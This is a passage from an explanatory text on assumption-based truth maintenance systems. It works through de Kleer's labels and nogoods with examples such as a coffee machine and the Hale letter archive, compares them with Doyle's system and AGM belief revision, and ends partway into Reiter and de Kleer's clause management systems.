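The procedure must end, because a finite number of assumptions allows only a finite number of environments. It may update the same node several times, and until it finishes, some labels can be incomplete or contain nogoods. The problem solver therefore has to wait for the update to finish before relying on the labels.

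### An example with five assumptions

De Kleer illustrates the algorithm with the equation x + y = 1. The program has five assumptions, A to E, and these labels:

- x + y = 1 has the label {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}.
- x = 1 has the label {{A, C}, {D, E}}.
- {A, B, E} is a nogood.

The problem solver infers y = 0 from the two equations and reports the justification. Each antecedent has two environments, so there are four unions:

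| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Kept |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Dropped: contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Dropped: superset of {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Kept |

The label of y = 0 is therefore {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

The ATMS drops the two environments for different reasons. It omits {A, B, C, D}, where y = 0 does hold, only because {A, B, C} already covers it. It drops {A, B, D, E} because that environment is impossible, so the program must not use it for y = 0 or anything else. Five assumptions allow 32 environments, and four of these contain the nogood. Among the other 28, y = 0 holds in exactly three: {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}.

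Suppose the program also has a node for "x is even", which rests on A alone. Because x cannot be both even and equal to 1, the problem solver reports a justification for ⊥ from these two nodes. The ATMS combines {A} with each environment of x = 1 and gets {A, C} and {A, D, E}. Neither contains the other or the existing nogood, so both become nogoods.

Step 5 then removes {A, C} from the label of x = 1 and {A, B, C} from the label of y = 0. The environment {B, C, D, E} remains because it does not contain A.

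The ATMS dropped {A, B, C, D} earlier only because {A, B, C} made it redundant. It should not restore {A, B, C, D} now that {A, B, C} is gone, because {A, B, C, D} also contains the nogood {A, C}. Every superset of an inconsistent environment is inconsistent, so the ATMS never has to restore a redundant environment after finding a new nogood.

Finally, suppose that B and E turn out to conflict. The new nogood {B, E} replaces {A, B, E} in the database because it excludes every environment that the older one did and more. It also removes the last environment from the label of y = 0.

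| | At first | After "x is even" clashes with x = 1 | After B clashes with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y = 1 | {A, B}, {B, C, D} | {A, B}, {B, C, D} | {A, B}, {B, C, D} |
| x = 1 | {A, C}, {D, E} | {D, E} | {D, E} |
| x is even | {A} | {A} | {A} |
| y = 0 | {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | none |
| Nogoods | {A, B, E} | {A, B, E}, {A, C}, {A, D, E} | {B, E}, {A, C}, {A, D, E} |

Each equation still holds in some environments, but no consistent environment supports both, because x + y = 1 now always needs B and x = 1 always needs E. The program therefore cannot derive y = 0, but it has no grounds to reject it either. If the problem solver later assumed y = 0 under a new assumption F, the label of y = 0 would become {{F}}.

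### When an observation contradicts a prediction

A contradiction triggers a repair in Doyle's system, whereas an ATMS records the nogood and continues with every other combination of assumptions. Forbus and de Kleer write that "the more contradictions the better", because each one reduces the number of environments that the ATMS may have to consider. The problem solver can attach a rule to a particular environment, and the rule runs if that environment becomes a nogood.

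Wotawa traces such a case in a model of a coffee machine, which makes coffee if it has water and beans and someone has requested a cup. The program makes three assumptions, Water, Beans and Request, so the label of "coffee" is {{Water, Beans, Request}}. Then someone observes that there is no coffee.

The observation enters as a premise with the label {{}}. Another justification leads from "coffee" and "no coffee" to ⊥. The union of {} and {Water, Beans, Request} is {Water, Beans, Request}, so this set becomes a nogood. The ATMS removes it from the label of "coffee", leaving that label empty.

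The model also has rules for reasoning backwards from the missing coffee. If the machine has water and someone has requested a cup, but there is no coffee, there must be no beans. "No beans" therefore gets the label {{Water, Request}}, and "no water" and "no request" get similar ones.

Next, someone looks into the tank and finds water. "Water is present" becomes a premise, so its label changes from {{Water}} to {{}}. The ATMS passes this change on, so "No beans" now depends only on {Request}, and the nogood shrinks to {Beans, Request}. Either the beans or the request must be missing. The ATMS updates the earlier contradiction without a separate instruction, because the same procedure that adds support to a node also makes nogoods smaller.

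### Both solutions in one label

In the three-variable puzzle where neighbouring factorials must differ, an ATMS saves work by keeping all contexts at once. The program makes an assumption for each possible value, six in all, and calculates one factorial from each. For example, the value of c for z = 1 has a label with a single environment, which contains only the assumption z = 1. That value holds in every consistent environment with z = 1, so the program never has to calculate it again or restore it.

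Comparing the factorials produces four nogoods, apart from the obvious ones that stop a variable from having two values:

- {x = 0, y = 0}
- {x = 1, y = 1}
- {y = 0, z = 0}
- {y = 1, z = 1}

Forbus and de Kleer describe a way to read the solutions from a label. For each variable, the programmer adds a node meaning "this variable has a value" and justifies it once from each possible choice. A goal node follows from all three of these nodes together, so its label has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate environments. Six contain at least one of the four nogoods. The remaining two, (x = 0, y = 1, z = 0) and (x = 1, y = 0, z = 1), are the puzzle's solutions.

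This label can become enormous when there are many choices, so Forbus and de Kleer recommend creating the goal node only after the program has found most of the nogoods. They also give a procedure that constructs the solutions without storing all the intermediate labels.

### Circular justifications

Doyle needed a special rule to stop X = 1 and Y = 3 from supporting each other after all the outside evidence had gone, but an ATMS avoids this circular support just by computing labels. Suppose a and b follow from each other and neither has any other justification. Both labels start empty, and combining an empty label with any other gives an empty label, so both stay empty.

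If a then gets an environment from elsewhere, the ATMS passes it on to b, and from b back to a. Since a already has this environment, its label does not change and the procedure stops. In a longer circle, the ATMS may add further assumptions to the environment along the way. The environment that comes back to a is then a superset of the original, so step 2 drops it.

Wotawa's model of the coffee machine contains such a circle, because water helps produce coffee and coffee implies that there was water. Before anyone observes that the coffee is missing, the system passes {Water, Beans, Request} from "coffee" back to "water is present". That node already has {Water}, so the larger set adds nothing.

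Circular justifications can still cause trouble when a program uses labels to construct an explanation. In the Hale archive, the diary lets the program infer either spouse's presence in Lisbon from the other's, and both nodes correctly have the label {{M}, {R}}. Suppose a reader asks why Hale was in Lisbon, given only R. The program looks for a justification whose antecedents hold in {R} and may pick the one that infers his presence from his wife's. If it then explains her presence by his, the explanation is circular and never reaches R.

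The label contains {R} only because of the hotel register, but it does not record which justification contributed which environment. It lists assumptions that suffice for the conclusion without showing how the conclusion follows from them. Forbus and de Kleer therefore warn that a program has to ignore the labels and trace the justifications to be sure its explanation is not circular.

### Why the order of inputs does not matter

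In Doyle's system, the order in which the program examines the nodes can determine which of two assignments it produces. De Kleer's labels do not depend on the order in which assumptions, nodes and justifications are added.

Suppose the problem solver in the example with five assumptions had derived y = 0 before the nogood was known and before it found that x = 1 also follows from D and E. At first x = 1 would have only the environment {A, C}, so y = 0 would have only {A, B, C}. When {D, E} arrived, the ATMS would combine it with {A, B} and {B, C, D}, adding {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E} to the label of y = 0. The nogood {A, B, E} would later remove {A, B, D, E}, leaving the same label as before, {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

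Practical programs save work when an antecedent gains a new environment. Forbus and de Kleer's version of the algorithm combines only that environment with the labels of the other antecedents. In this example, it forms two new unions, whereas the simple version would form all four.

Gunter, Ngair and colleagues (1990), in *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's*, proved that the result is the same in every case. For each node they consider the full set of environments in which it holds, supersets included, and set nogoods aside at first. Applying a justification adds to the consequent's set every environment that belongs to the sets of all the antecedents. This operation has three useful properties:

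- It never removes an environment.
- If the sets are larger to begin with, they are at least as large afterwards.
- Applying the same justification twice in a row adds nothing the second time.

Mathematicians call an operation with these properties a closure operation. If we keep applying a collection of closure operations to a finite structure until none of them changes anything, we reach the same result whatever order we choose. Gunter and colleagues show that this result contains exactly the environments from which each node logically follows.

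The argument still holds with nogoods. New justifications can add inconsistent environments but never make one consistent again, so the ATMS can remove them from the labels after every step or all at once at the end. In *On logical foundations of the ATMS*, Fujiwara and Honiden (1991) also proved the update algorithm correct, using the logic to which these justifications belong.

The order can still affect how much work the ATMS does. It can also affect the final labels indirectly, if the problem solver uses them to decide which inference to try next. A different order may then lead the problem solver to report different justifications, and the guarantee holds only when the justifications are the same.

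### Sets as strings of bits

An ATMS spends most of its time forming unions and checking whether one set contains another. De Kleer found that a straightforward implementation would be too slow, so he represented each environment as a bit-vector, a string of zeros and ones with one position for each assumption. A one means that the assumption belongs to the set. With the five assumptions in the order A, B, C, D, E:

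| Set | Bit-vector |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | 11000 |
| {D, E} | 00011 |
| {A, B, D, E} | 11011 |
| {A, B, E} | 11001 |

The computer forms the union of {A, B} and {D, E} with the operation OR, which puts a one wherever either vector has a one. The result is 11011.

To check whether this union contains the nogood 11001, the program flips every bit of 11011 to get 00100, where each one marks an assumption missing from the union. It then applies AND to the nogood and the flipped vector, which keeps a one only where both have a one. The result of 11001 AND 00100 is 00000, so the union contains every assumption in the nogood, and the program drops the union. For {B, C, D, E}, or 01111, the flipped vector is 10000, and 11001 AND 10000 is 10000. The remaining one shows that A is in the nogood but not in this environment, so the program keeps the environment.

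Processors perform these operations on many bits at once. With 64-bit words, a vector for 1,000 assumptions takes up 16 words, so a union takes 16 OR operations.

De Kleer saves further work by storing each environment only once, in a table that the program searches by bit-vector. Different nodes often produce the same union, and the program then finds the existing entry instead of checking the union against the nogoods again. It compares a new environment only with nogoods that are no larger, since a set cannot contain a larger one.

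Because pairs of incompatible assumptions are so common, each assumption has a second bit-vector that marks all the assumptions that conflict with it. This is especially useful for choices such as the value of x in the puzzle. If x could have a hundred values, the program would otherwise need 4,950 nogoods, one for each pair. With the extra vectors, it can reject an impossible pair before creating the environment.

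The length of a bit-vector depends on how many assumptions the program has ever made, even if an environment contains only two of them. A sorted list of the two would be shorter, but slower to combine on ordinary hardware. De Kleer therefore lets the program delete an assumption and give its position to another once the assumption has become inconsistent or everything it directly supports is settled as true or false. In his experience, the program could typically do this for about 30 per cent of the assumptions.

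## What happens when an assumption is withdrawn

"Withdrawing an assumption" can mean several things. An archivist may set the assumption aside to see what the catalogue looks like without it, or she may discover that it cannot be right. She may also keep the assumption but reject an inference the program drew from it, or learn that a conclusion is false whatever the reasons for it. These events are easy to confuse because each can make the same conclusion disappear from view, but an ATMS treats them differently, and the resulting labels differ.

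### Four events in the Hale catalogue

The Hale catalogue again has the assumptions M (the envelope), S (the survey) and R (the hotel register), and {M, S} is a nogood. The date of the letter and the purchase of the house each have the label {{M}}. Hale's presence in Lisbon and his wife's presence there each have the label {{M}, {R}}. The archivist is working in the context of {M, R}, and each event below starts from that context.

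Suppose she drops M from the context to see what the catalogue contains without the guess about the envelope. She moves from {M, R} to {R}, and no label changes. The new context no longer includes the date or the house, but it still includes the conclusion that Hale and his wife are in Lisbon, which rests on the register. She can go back to {M, R} at any time.

Suppose instead that M proves inconsistent. A watermark shows that the letter's paper was new in 1912, so Hale cannot have written on it in March 1911. The date rests on M alone, so {M} becomes a nogood and replaces the larger nogood {M, S}. The ATMS removes {M} from every label. The date and the house then have empty labels, and Lisbon has only {R}. The archivist can't go back to {M, R} because that environment is no longer consistent. The earlier clash between M and S ruled out only the combination, and M stayed in the labels because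 the survey might have been wrong.

In the third case, a colleague points out that a postmark shows where an envelope was posted, not necessarily where the writer was. Hale may have given the letter to a friend who was sailing to Lisbon. This objection is to an inference step, so M remains in place. The program withdraws the step from the postmark to Hale's presence in Lisbon but keeps the step from the postmark to the date. The conclusions about the date and the house keep {M} in their labels, while the conclusion that Hale was in Lisbon keeps only {R}.

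Finally, port records may show that Hale spent the whole of March 1911 in Cork. The program enters "Hale was not in Lisbon" as a premise and reports that it contradicts "Hale was in Lisbon", so {M} and {R} both become nogoods. "Hale was in Lisbon" then loses its whole label, and so do the conclusions about the date and the house, although the port records have no bearing on when Hale wrote the letter.

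| Event | Hale wrote the letter in March 1911 | Hale was in Lisbon in March 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | {M} | {M}, {R} |
| The archivist moves from {M, R} to {R} | {M}, but absent from the new context | {M}, {R}, and present in the new context |
| M proves inconsistent | none | {R} |
| The program withdraws the step from the postmark to Lisbon | {M} | {R} |
| The program learns that Hale was not in Lisbon | none | none |

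The last row would change if the archivist doubted the port records and entered them under a separate assumption, P. The nogoods would then be {M, P} and {R, P}. Lisbon would keep {M} and {R} in its label, its denial would have the label {{P}}, and no context could contain both.

A node with an empty label can still gain support later. The discovery of the watermark left the letter's date without support, but a dated draft could provide some. A node that the problem solver has marked as false cannot gain support, because de Kleer's program adds any new environment for it directly to the nogood database. If someone finds a Lisbon restaurant bill with Hale's signature, and the program assumes that the bill is genuine, that assumption immediately becomes a nogood.

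A user may want to remove a conclusion without asserting that it is false. Shapiro's rule for an ATMS is to drop at least one assumption from each environment in the conclusion's label that the current context contains. To remove Lisbon from the context of {M, R}, the archivist has to drop both M and R. If a label contains {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}, dropping B alone is enough. A program that uses a system like Doyle's has to search by tracing the conclusion back to its assumptions, retracting one of them along with everything that depended on it, and repeating this until the conclusion goes out.

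### Changing context without retracting anything

When the archivist switches context, the labels don't change. For each node that interests her, the program only has to repeat the subset test, checking whether the new environment contains any environment in the node's label. The ATMS has nothing to retract, because it recorded the conditions under which it follows that Hale was in Lisbon, rather than a current belief that he was. Those conditions are the same in every context.

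Results carry over between contexts for the same reason. If the program derives a value from F and G while exploring {B, C, F, G}, that value is already present when it turns to {B, D, F, G}. In Doyle's system, switching from C to D would require recomputing the state of every node that might depend on C.

### Withdrawing an inference step

The third event in the catalogue, deleting a justification, is the awkward one for an ATMS. Deleting it directly means discarding and recomputing the labels of its consequent and everything derived from that consequent. De Kleer considers this part easy. Deletion is harder if those derivations lead to a contradiction, because a nogood may also have to be removed.

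The example with five assumptions, A to E, shows why. It ended with a conflict between B and E. The resulting nogood, {B, E}, replaced the larger {A, B, E} and removed {B, C, D, E}, the last environment in the label of y = 0. Suppose the program deletes the justification behind that conflict. The ATMS then has to put {A, B, E} back among the nogoods, since A, B and E still cannot hold together. It also has to restore the environment that y = 0 lost, along with any environment containing both B and E that other nodes lost. The labels don't record these losses, so the ATMS has to recompute the missing environments from the justifications. De Kleer's program has a correct procedure for this, but he calls it very inefficient.

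His remedy is to add an extra assumption to the antecedents of any step that may have to be withdrawn. If the step behind the conflict had cited an assumption T, the nogood would have been {B, E, T}. That nogood would not replace {A, B, E}, and it would leave {B, C, D, E} in the label of y = 0. While the step is in use, the program works in contexts that include T, where it cannot combine B with E. To withdraw the step permanently, the problem solver reports that T is unacceptable. The ATMS then removes every environment that contains T and has nothing to restore. To suspend the step temporarily, the program can leave T out of the context.

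Such an assumption would have helped with the port records too. Let T now be the assumption that Hale was in the place where someone posted his letter. Lisbon then has the label {{M, T}, {R}}, and the port records produce the nogoods {M, T} and {R}. M remains usable, so the program keeps the date of the letter and the purchase of the house. Without T, M was the only assumption on that line of support, so the ATMS rejected the envelope because of a mistake about postmarks.

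With this method, every extra assumption makes the environments longer, and the designer has to guess in advance which steps might fail. If the guess is wrong, the program has to use the inefficient procedure.

### When two defaults clash

A contradiction affects much less in an ATMS than one might expect. De Kleer shows this with two defaults, A and C. (A default is something that a program believes unless it has evidence to the contrary.) A gives b, C gives d, and A and C together give e. At first nothing prevents the program from believing all five. It then learns that b and d contradict each other. The union of {A} and {C} becomes a nogood, and the labels change as follows:

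| Node | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| b | {A} | {A} |
| d | {C} | {C} |
| e | {A, C} | none |

Only e loses its label, because only e depended on both defaults. The set of beliefs {A, b, C, d, e} has split into {A, b} and {C, d}, and the program can keep reasoning in each.

De Kleer contrasts this with a program that takes a and c as plain facts. The contradiction then follows from facts the program cannot retract. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, but de Kleer observes that few problem solvers would actually derive them all, and that results unconnected to the contradiction remain useful. The difficulty is identifying those results without much computation, which an ATMS can do by checking its labels.

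Doyle's system would have to remove the contradiction by retracting A or C. If it retracted C, d would go out along with e, although d is acceptable without b.

### De Kleer's criticisms of single-state systems

De Kleer calls this "overzealous contradiction avoidance". It is one of several faults he finds in systems with a single current state, and he offers a remedy for each.

| Fault in a single-state system | Remedy in the ATMS |
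|---|---|
| It holds one solution at a time, so the program cannot compare two | Contradictory solutions coexist in the labels |
| If A and B clash, work on one of them stops altogether | Work stops only on results that need both A and B |
| Changing assumptions is costly, and the program cannot specify the state it wants | A set of assumptions specifies a state completely |
| What counts as an assumption shifts with the current support | Assumptions stay fixed |

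The first fault mattered to de Kleer because of his own programs. One of them, QUAL, worked out the purpose of an electronic circuit from its diagram. It reasoned about whether quantities rise or fall, without exact numbers, so it usually found several ways the circuit might behave. A circuit normally has only one purpose, and QUAL identified it by comparing these possibilities side by side.

De Kleer complains that a program may want to change an assumption temporarily to see what follows, but that the only direct way to do this in Doyle's system is to introduce a contradiction, which the program cannot remove afterwards. Some programmers got around this by saving a snapshot of every node and later resetting the whole database to it. That brings back the defect of chronological backtracking, since whatever the program has learned since the snapshot does not easily carry over. De Kleer's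 account may be a little harsh. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes a simplified version of the system in which a program can delete reasons as well as add them, though the affected beliefs must be worked out again after each deletion.

Because the assumptions are fixed, a program can compare conclusions by what they rest on. It can look for the conclusion that needs the fewest assumptions, or test whether one conclusion guarantees another. Conclusion a guarantees b if every environment of a contains some environment of b. In the catalogue, the only environment of the house purchase is {M}, which is also in the label of Lisbon, so every context with the purchase has Hale in Lisbon. The reverse fails because {R} is also in the label of Lisbon and does not support the purchase.

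De Kleer adds a subtler problem, which he calls "unouting". Suppose x and y can each be 1 or 2, and a program has to compute z = (1000xy)! and r = (100xy)! both when x and y differ and when they are equal. It begins with x = 1, y = 1 and the assumption that x and y differ. It computes z, then detects the contradiction and stops before it gets to r. Later it tries x = 1 and y = 1 with the assumption that they are equal. A TMS restores z but cannot restore r, which was never computed. The program must either run all its rules again, which computes z twice, or go without r. In an ATMS, the contradiction stops work only on the combination of all three assumptions. Work on {x = 1, y = 1} continues, and both results are then available wherever x and y are 1.

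This remedy works best when the program needs every solution, or when there is only one. De Kleer concedes that an ATMS is built to find all solutions and takes extra work to limit to fewer, whereas a conventional TMS is built to find one and takes extra work to extend to many. An office that needs one workable time for a meeting gains little from seeing every possible timetable. In the same year, de Kleer and Williams (1986) addressed how to control an ATMS in *Back to Backtracking*.

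### Does a belief need a standing reason?

Doyle and de Kleer agree that a conclusion should be withdrawn when it loses its last support. Philosophers call this a foundations theory of belief. A rational agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, and chains of reasons must end in basic beliefs and not be circular. Under the rival coherence theory, an agent may keep any belief that fits with the rest, however it arose, and should change its beliefs as little as possible when new information arrives.

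The best-known formal theory on the coherence side is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. Expansion, K + p, adds p and all that follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for contraction, in which Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X:

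| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | p is gone |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Removing something absent changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p does not matter |
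| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything |

To revise K by p, the agent first removes the negation of p and then adds p, so K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The postulates do not determine which beliefs to give up. An agent who believes p and q but must stop believing "p and q" can keep either one. Gärdenfors therefore added an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first.

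Doyle matches these operations to his own system. Expansion corresponds to adding a premise, contraction to removing every reason for a node, and revision to dependency-directed backtracking. Few people made such comparisons for a long time, and Shapiro found in 1998 that the two research traditions hardly ever cited each other. He mentions two AGM proposals that, according to another analysis, amounted to chronological backtracking, the method that truth maintenance was meant to replace.

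### Gärdenfors's objections and Doyle's reply

In *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, Gärdenfors (2011) compares the two kinds of theory and prefers coherence. Doyle's 1992 paper answers his objections and related ones from the philosopher Gilbert Harman.

One objection to recording the reasons for beliefs comes from psychology. In experiments, people rarely remember why they believe something, and they often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Harman and Gärdenfors infer that people do not keep track of their reasons. Doyle accepts the observation but replies that most research on belief revision in artificial intelligence aims at useful programs, and that people may well prefer a program that reasons better than they do. He adds that a program can record reasons without always acting on them. He and Michael Wellman had designed a system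 that used its records to revise beliefs only when this seemed worthwhile.

Harman also objects that foundations theories are not conservative enough, because he thinks a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up. Doyle points out that his system can express this policy. When a belief is first adopted, the program gives it a second justification with an empty in-list and with "this belief has been directly challenged" on the out-list, so the belief survives the loss of its original reason. If "conservative" means only that revisions should be small, Doyle sees no difference between the two sides, since his update procedure is already designed to change as few beliefs as possible.

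Gärdenfors's main objection is that justifications seldom fail, so the benefit of tracking them does not justify the effort. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compares this effort with what his own method requires. If no justification has an out-list, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With out-lists it can grow exponentially, but so can the time for a revision based on entrenchment, even if the ordering never changes. To contain the same information as the reasons, the ordering would have to change whenever the agent found a new reason. Doyle admits that he cannot calculate how much time these changes would add. Almeida and Casals (2026) similarly write in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM's exact operations are infeasible for large applications, so programs have to approximate them.

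Doyle's figures refute the claim that keeping records of reasons uses more resources than the alternative. They don't show that the records are worth keeping in a program whose evidence hardly ever fails, and half of Gärdenfors's argument was that they aren't.

His last objection is that stored reasons are superfluous because the entrenchment ordering already contains them. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and so believes that Oscar is wearing his hat. She then gives up the belief about the rain. Whether she keeps the belief about the hat depends on which of two other beliefs is more entrenched: "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" or "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the second is more entrenched and she gives up the belief about the hat too. She keeps it if he wears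 his hat in any weather, because the first is then more entrenched.

So one might use the ordering to define p as a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q. Doyle objects that this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. In the Hale catalogue, the archivist can give up either the envelope or the hotel register and still place Hale in Lisbon, so the definition counts neither as a reason for placing him there. An ATMS label handles this case easily, but so far the definition works only for beliefs with a single support. Gärdenfors hoped that someone would find a better one.

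### A test: Cleopatra's children

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a belief that loses its evidence. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Soon afterwards she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child.

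In an ATMS, all the beliefs from the book would depend on an assumption B, the decision to trust the book. The statements "Cleopatra had a son", "Cleopatra had a daughter" and "Cleopatra had a child" would each have the label {{B}}. When the reader drops B, all three leave the context. The reliable source adds a new assumption, W, and the label of "Cleopatra had a child" becomes {{B}, {W}}. In the context of {W}, the reader believes that Cleopatra had a child but has no opinion about whether it was a son or a daughter, which is what the evidence warrants.

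AGM gives a stranger result, because Recovery implies that when she accepts again that Cleopatra had a child, she also regains her beliefs in the son and the daughter. This can happen only if, after giving up her belief in the children, she still believed "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", for which her only source is the novel.

The earlier step is also a problem. The case stipulates that she gives up her belief in the children, but she learned only that the book is a novel. That does not contradict the existence of a son, since novels contain plenty of true statements. If she had never considered what kind of book it was, under AGM she would add the new fact and keep everything else. If she had believed that it was a history, she would have to give that up, and whether she also gave up her belief in the son would depend on the entrenchment ordering, as with Oscar's hat. A suitable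 ordering gives the right answer, but whoever sets it up must already know that the belief in the son depends on the book. Almeida and Casals point out more generally that AGM has no way to mark where a belief came from once it is in the set.

Researchers in the AGM tradition have developed a version that avoids the problem with Recovery. It works on a belief base, which contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently and not their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy,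 Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Their belief sets, which include consequences, were the same, so the difference must come from which beliefs each man held independently.

Kernel contraction, a method for changing a belief base, closely resembles de Kleer's use of labels. To remove a statement, the agent finds every minimal set of basic beliefs that implies it and gives up at least one belief from each set. Shapiro gives the same rule for removing a conclusion from an ATMS context. Almeida and Casals regard kernel contraction as a formal successor to the dependency records of the early TMSs.

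The encyclopedia warns against treating belief bases as the foundations side of the dispute and belief sets as the coherence side. A coherentist need not think that "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" supports a person's other beliefs if she believes it only because she believes that Paris is the capital. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set, and suggests that the coherence relevant to justification holds among non-derived beliefs. On that view, both sides need to know which beliefs a person derived from others.

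The Cleopatra case also shows a weakness in the foundations approach. Cleopatra did have three sons and a daughter. A reader who had come across this fact several times, but had recorded only the novel as her source, would give up a true belief for which she once had good evidence. Dropping unsupported beliefs works well only if the record of support is reasonably complete. Harman's policy of keeping them protects against gaps in that record.

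Doyle's extra justification would let a program follow Harman's policy here, but the programmer has to decide what counts as a direct challenge. If only a denial counts, the program keeps believing in the son after it learns that the book is a novel. If discrediting the source also counts, the program must find the beliefs that came from that source, which requires the dependency record. An ATMS designer could get a similar effect by adding an assumption H that represents the decision to keep an old belief although its source has failed. The belief in the son would then have the label {{B}, {H}}, and anyone who looked at it in the context of {H} would see that it no longer rests on any evidence.

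## What a label means in logic

The label {{B}, {H}} for the belief in Cleopatra's son means that if B or H holds, then Cleopatra had a son. De Kleer reads every label this way, with "and" between the assumptions in an environment and "or" between the environments. His four conditions determine which environments belong in a label, but he stated them for one kind of program. In 1987, Reiter and de Kleer derived labels from a more general definition in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Their definition makes clearer what a label means and which inferences the basic ATMS misses.

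### Clause management systems

A literal is a symbol or its negation, such as h or ¬h. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", such as ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c. This clause is equivalent to "if a and b, then c", because both are false only when a and b are true and c is false. A programmer can therefore rewrite any justification as a clause. The nogood {M, S} becomes ¬M ∨ ¬S, since at least one of the assumptions must be false.

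A Horn clause contains at most one symbol without a negation sign. A justification has exactly one, its consequent, and a nogood has none, so the basic ATMS uses only Horn clauses. The clause "A or B" is not a Horn clause because it has two symbols without a negation sign.

Reiter and de Kleer describe a clause management system (CMS), which takes the place of the TMS and accepts clauses of every kind. The problem solver can send it a clause to store, or query it with a clause C. In reply to a query, the CMS returns every shortest clause X that meets two conditions:

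- "X or C" follows from the clauses received so far.
- X alone does not follow from them.

"Shortest" means that no smaller part of X would meet the conditions. One answer may still be longer than another.

The answers are useful because "X or C" is equivalent to "if not X, then C". If X is ¬M ∨ ¬T, its negation is "M and T", so M and T together are enough for C, and neither can be left out. Negating an answer therefore always gives a minimal support for C. The second condition excludes contradictory supports. If X already followed from the stored clauses, its negation would contradict them, and together they would imply every conclusion.

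### From clauses to labels

An implicate of a set of clauses is any clause that follows from the set. It is a prime implicate if no smaller part of it also follows. (Reiter and de Kleer wrote "prime implicant", a term from circuit design, where engineers use the mirror image of the same idea to save on gates.)

If the query is a single symbol n, the CMS can find the answers by taking each prime implicate that contains n and removing n. To see why, suppose X is an answer. Then X ∨ n is an implicate, so it contains some prime implicate. That prime implicate must include n, or X would follow on its own. It must also include all of X, or there would be a shorter answer. So X ∨ n is itself prime.

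For a longer query, the CMS also has to discard any answer that contains a shorter one. Suppose the stored clauses are p ∨ a and p ∨ q ∨ b, and the query is a ∨ b. Removing a and b from the clauses leaves p and p ∨ q, and the CMS discards p ∨ q because it contains p.

The Hale catalogue provides a small example. Let d mean that Hale wrote the letter in March 1911, h that he was in Lisbon that month, and w that his wife was. M, R and S are again the assumptions about the envelope, the register and the survey. If we leave out the premises, which hold anyway, the problem solver sends five clauses:

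1. ¬M ∨ d
2. ¬M ∨ h
3. ¬R ∨ h
4. ¬h ∨ w
5. ¬d ∨ ¬S

The CMS can find the prime implicates by resolution. If one clause contains a symbol and another contains its negation, resolution removes both and joins what is left. The CMS adds the result to the set, deletes any clause that contains a smaller one, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Here resolution produces three new clauses, and none of the eight contains another:

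| Prime implicate | Origin | Contribution to the ATMS |
|---|---|---|
| ¬M ∨ d | Clause 1 | {M} in the label of d |
| ¬M ∨ h | Clause 2 | {M} in the label of h |
| ¬R ∨ h | Clause 3 | {R} in the label of h |
| ¬h ∨ w | Clause 4 | None, because h is not an assumption |
| ¬d ∨ ¬S | Clause 5 | None, because d is not an assumption |
| ¬M ∨ ¬S | Clauses 1 and 5 | The nogood {M, S} |
| ¬M ∨ w | Clauses 2 and 4 | {M} in the label of w |
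| ¬R ∨ w | Clauses 3 and 4 | {R} in the label of w |

The labels of h and w are both {{M}, {R}}, as before. Reiter and de Kleer prove that, in general, an environment {A₁, …, Aₖ} belongs to the label of n exactly when ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₖ ∨ n is a prime implicate of the justifications. The rule also covers assumptions. If the justifications entail neither M nor ¬M, then M ∨ ¬M is a prime implicate, so {M} is in M's own label.

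De Kleer's four conditions follow from this rule. A label is sound because every clause used to build it is an implicate, and complete because all the prime ones are used. It is minimal and consistent because those implicates are prime. For example, ¬M ∨ ¬S ∨ w follows from the five clauses, but so does the shorter clause ¬M ∨ ¬S, so the longer one is not prime and {M, S} is not in the label of w.

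### Labels as explanations

Abduction is inferring a hypothesis from an observation that it would explain, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles. Reiter and de Kleer present the CMS as a tool for abduction because its answers, once negated, are the simplest hypotheses from which the observation would follow.

They illustrate this with abstract symbols, but their three rules also fit a damp cellar:

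- If the pump is running, the drain is blocked and it has rained, the cellar is damp.
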